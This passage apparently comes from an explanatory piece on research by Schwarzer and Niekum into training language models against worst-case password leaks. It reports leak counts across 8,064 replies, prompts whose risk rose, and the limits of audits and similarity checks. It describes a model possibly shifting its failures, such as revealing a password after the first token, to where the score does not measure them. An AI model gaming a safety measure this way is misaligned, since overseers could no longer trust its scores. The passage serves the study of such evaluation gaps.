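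A model might also shift its failures to where the score doesn't measure them. The password score measured only the first token of a reply, so a model could have lowered it by revealing the password later. To check, the researchers generated 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token. The trained version leaked it in none. This is good evidence that training didn't just delay the leak, but if many replies came from the same prompts, counting them as 8,064 independent tests would overstate that evidence.

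Some prompts can become riskier even when the worst case improves. In one set of 935 password prompts, the highest leak probability fell from 38% to about one in 77,000, but the probability rose for 33 prompts, in one case by a factor of about 150. All 33 stayed below the new maximum. In a hospital, though, a lower maximum would not help a patient whose own risk had risen.

The forecast also stops being an independent check once a developer has trained the model to match it. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend auditing trained models with measurements not used in training. They did this for the leaks, but their new prompts were all of kinds used in training. For a medical model, a stricter audit would include types of emergency that the developer had kept out of the forecast training.

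Checking that later cases resemble the training cases isn't enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that, when the number of cases is large enough, two populations of risk scores can be almost identical on standard measures of overall similarity and still have very different worst cases. The difference can come from a type of case so rare that it hardly affects the overall comparison.
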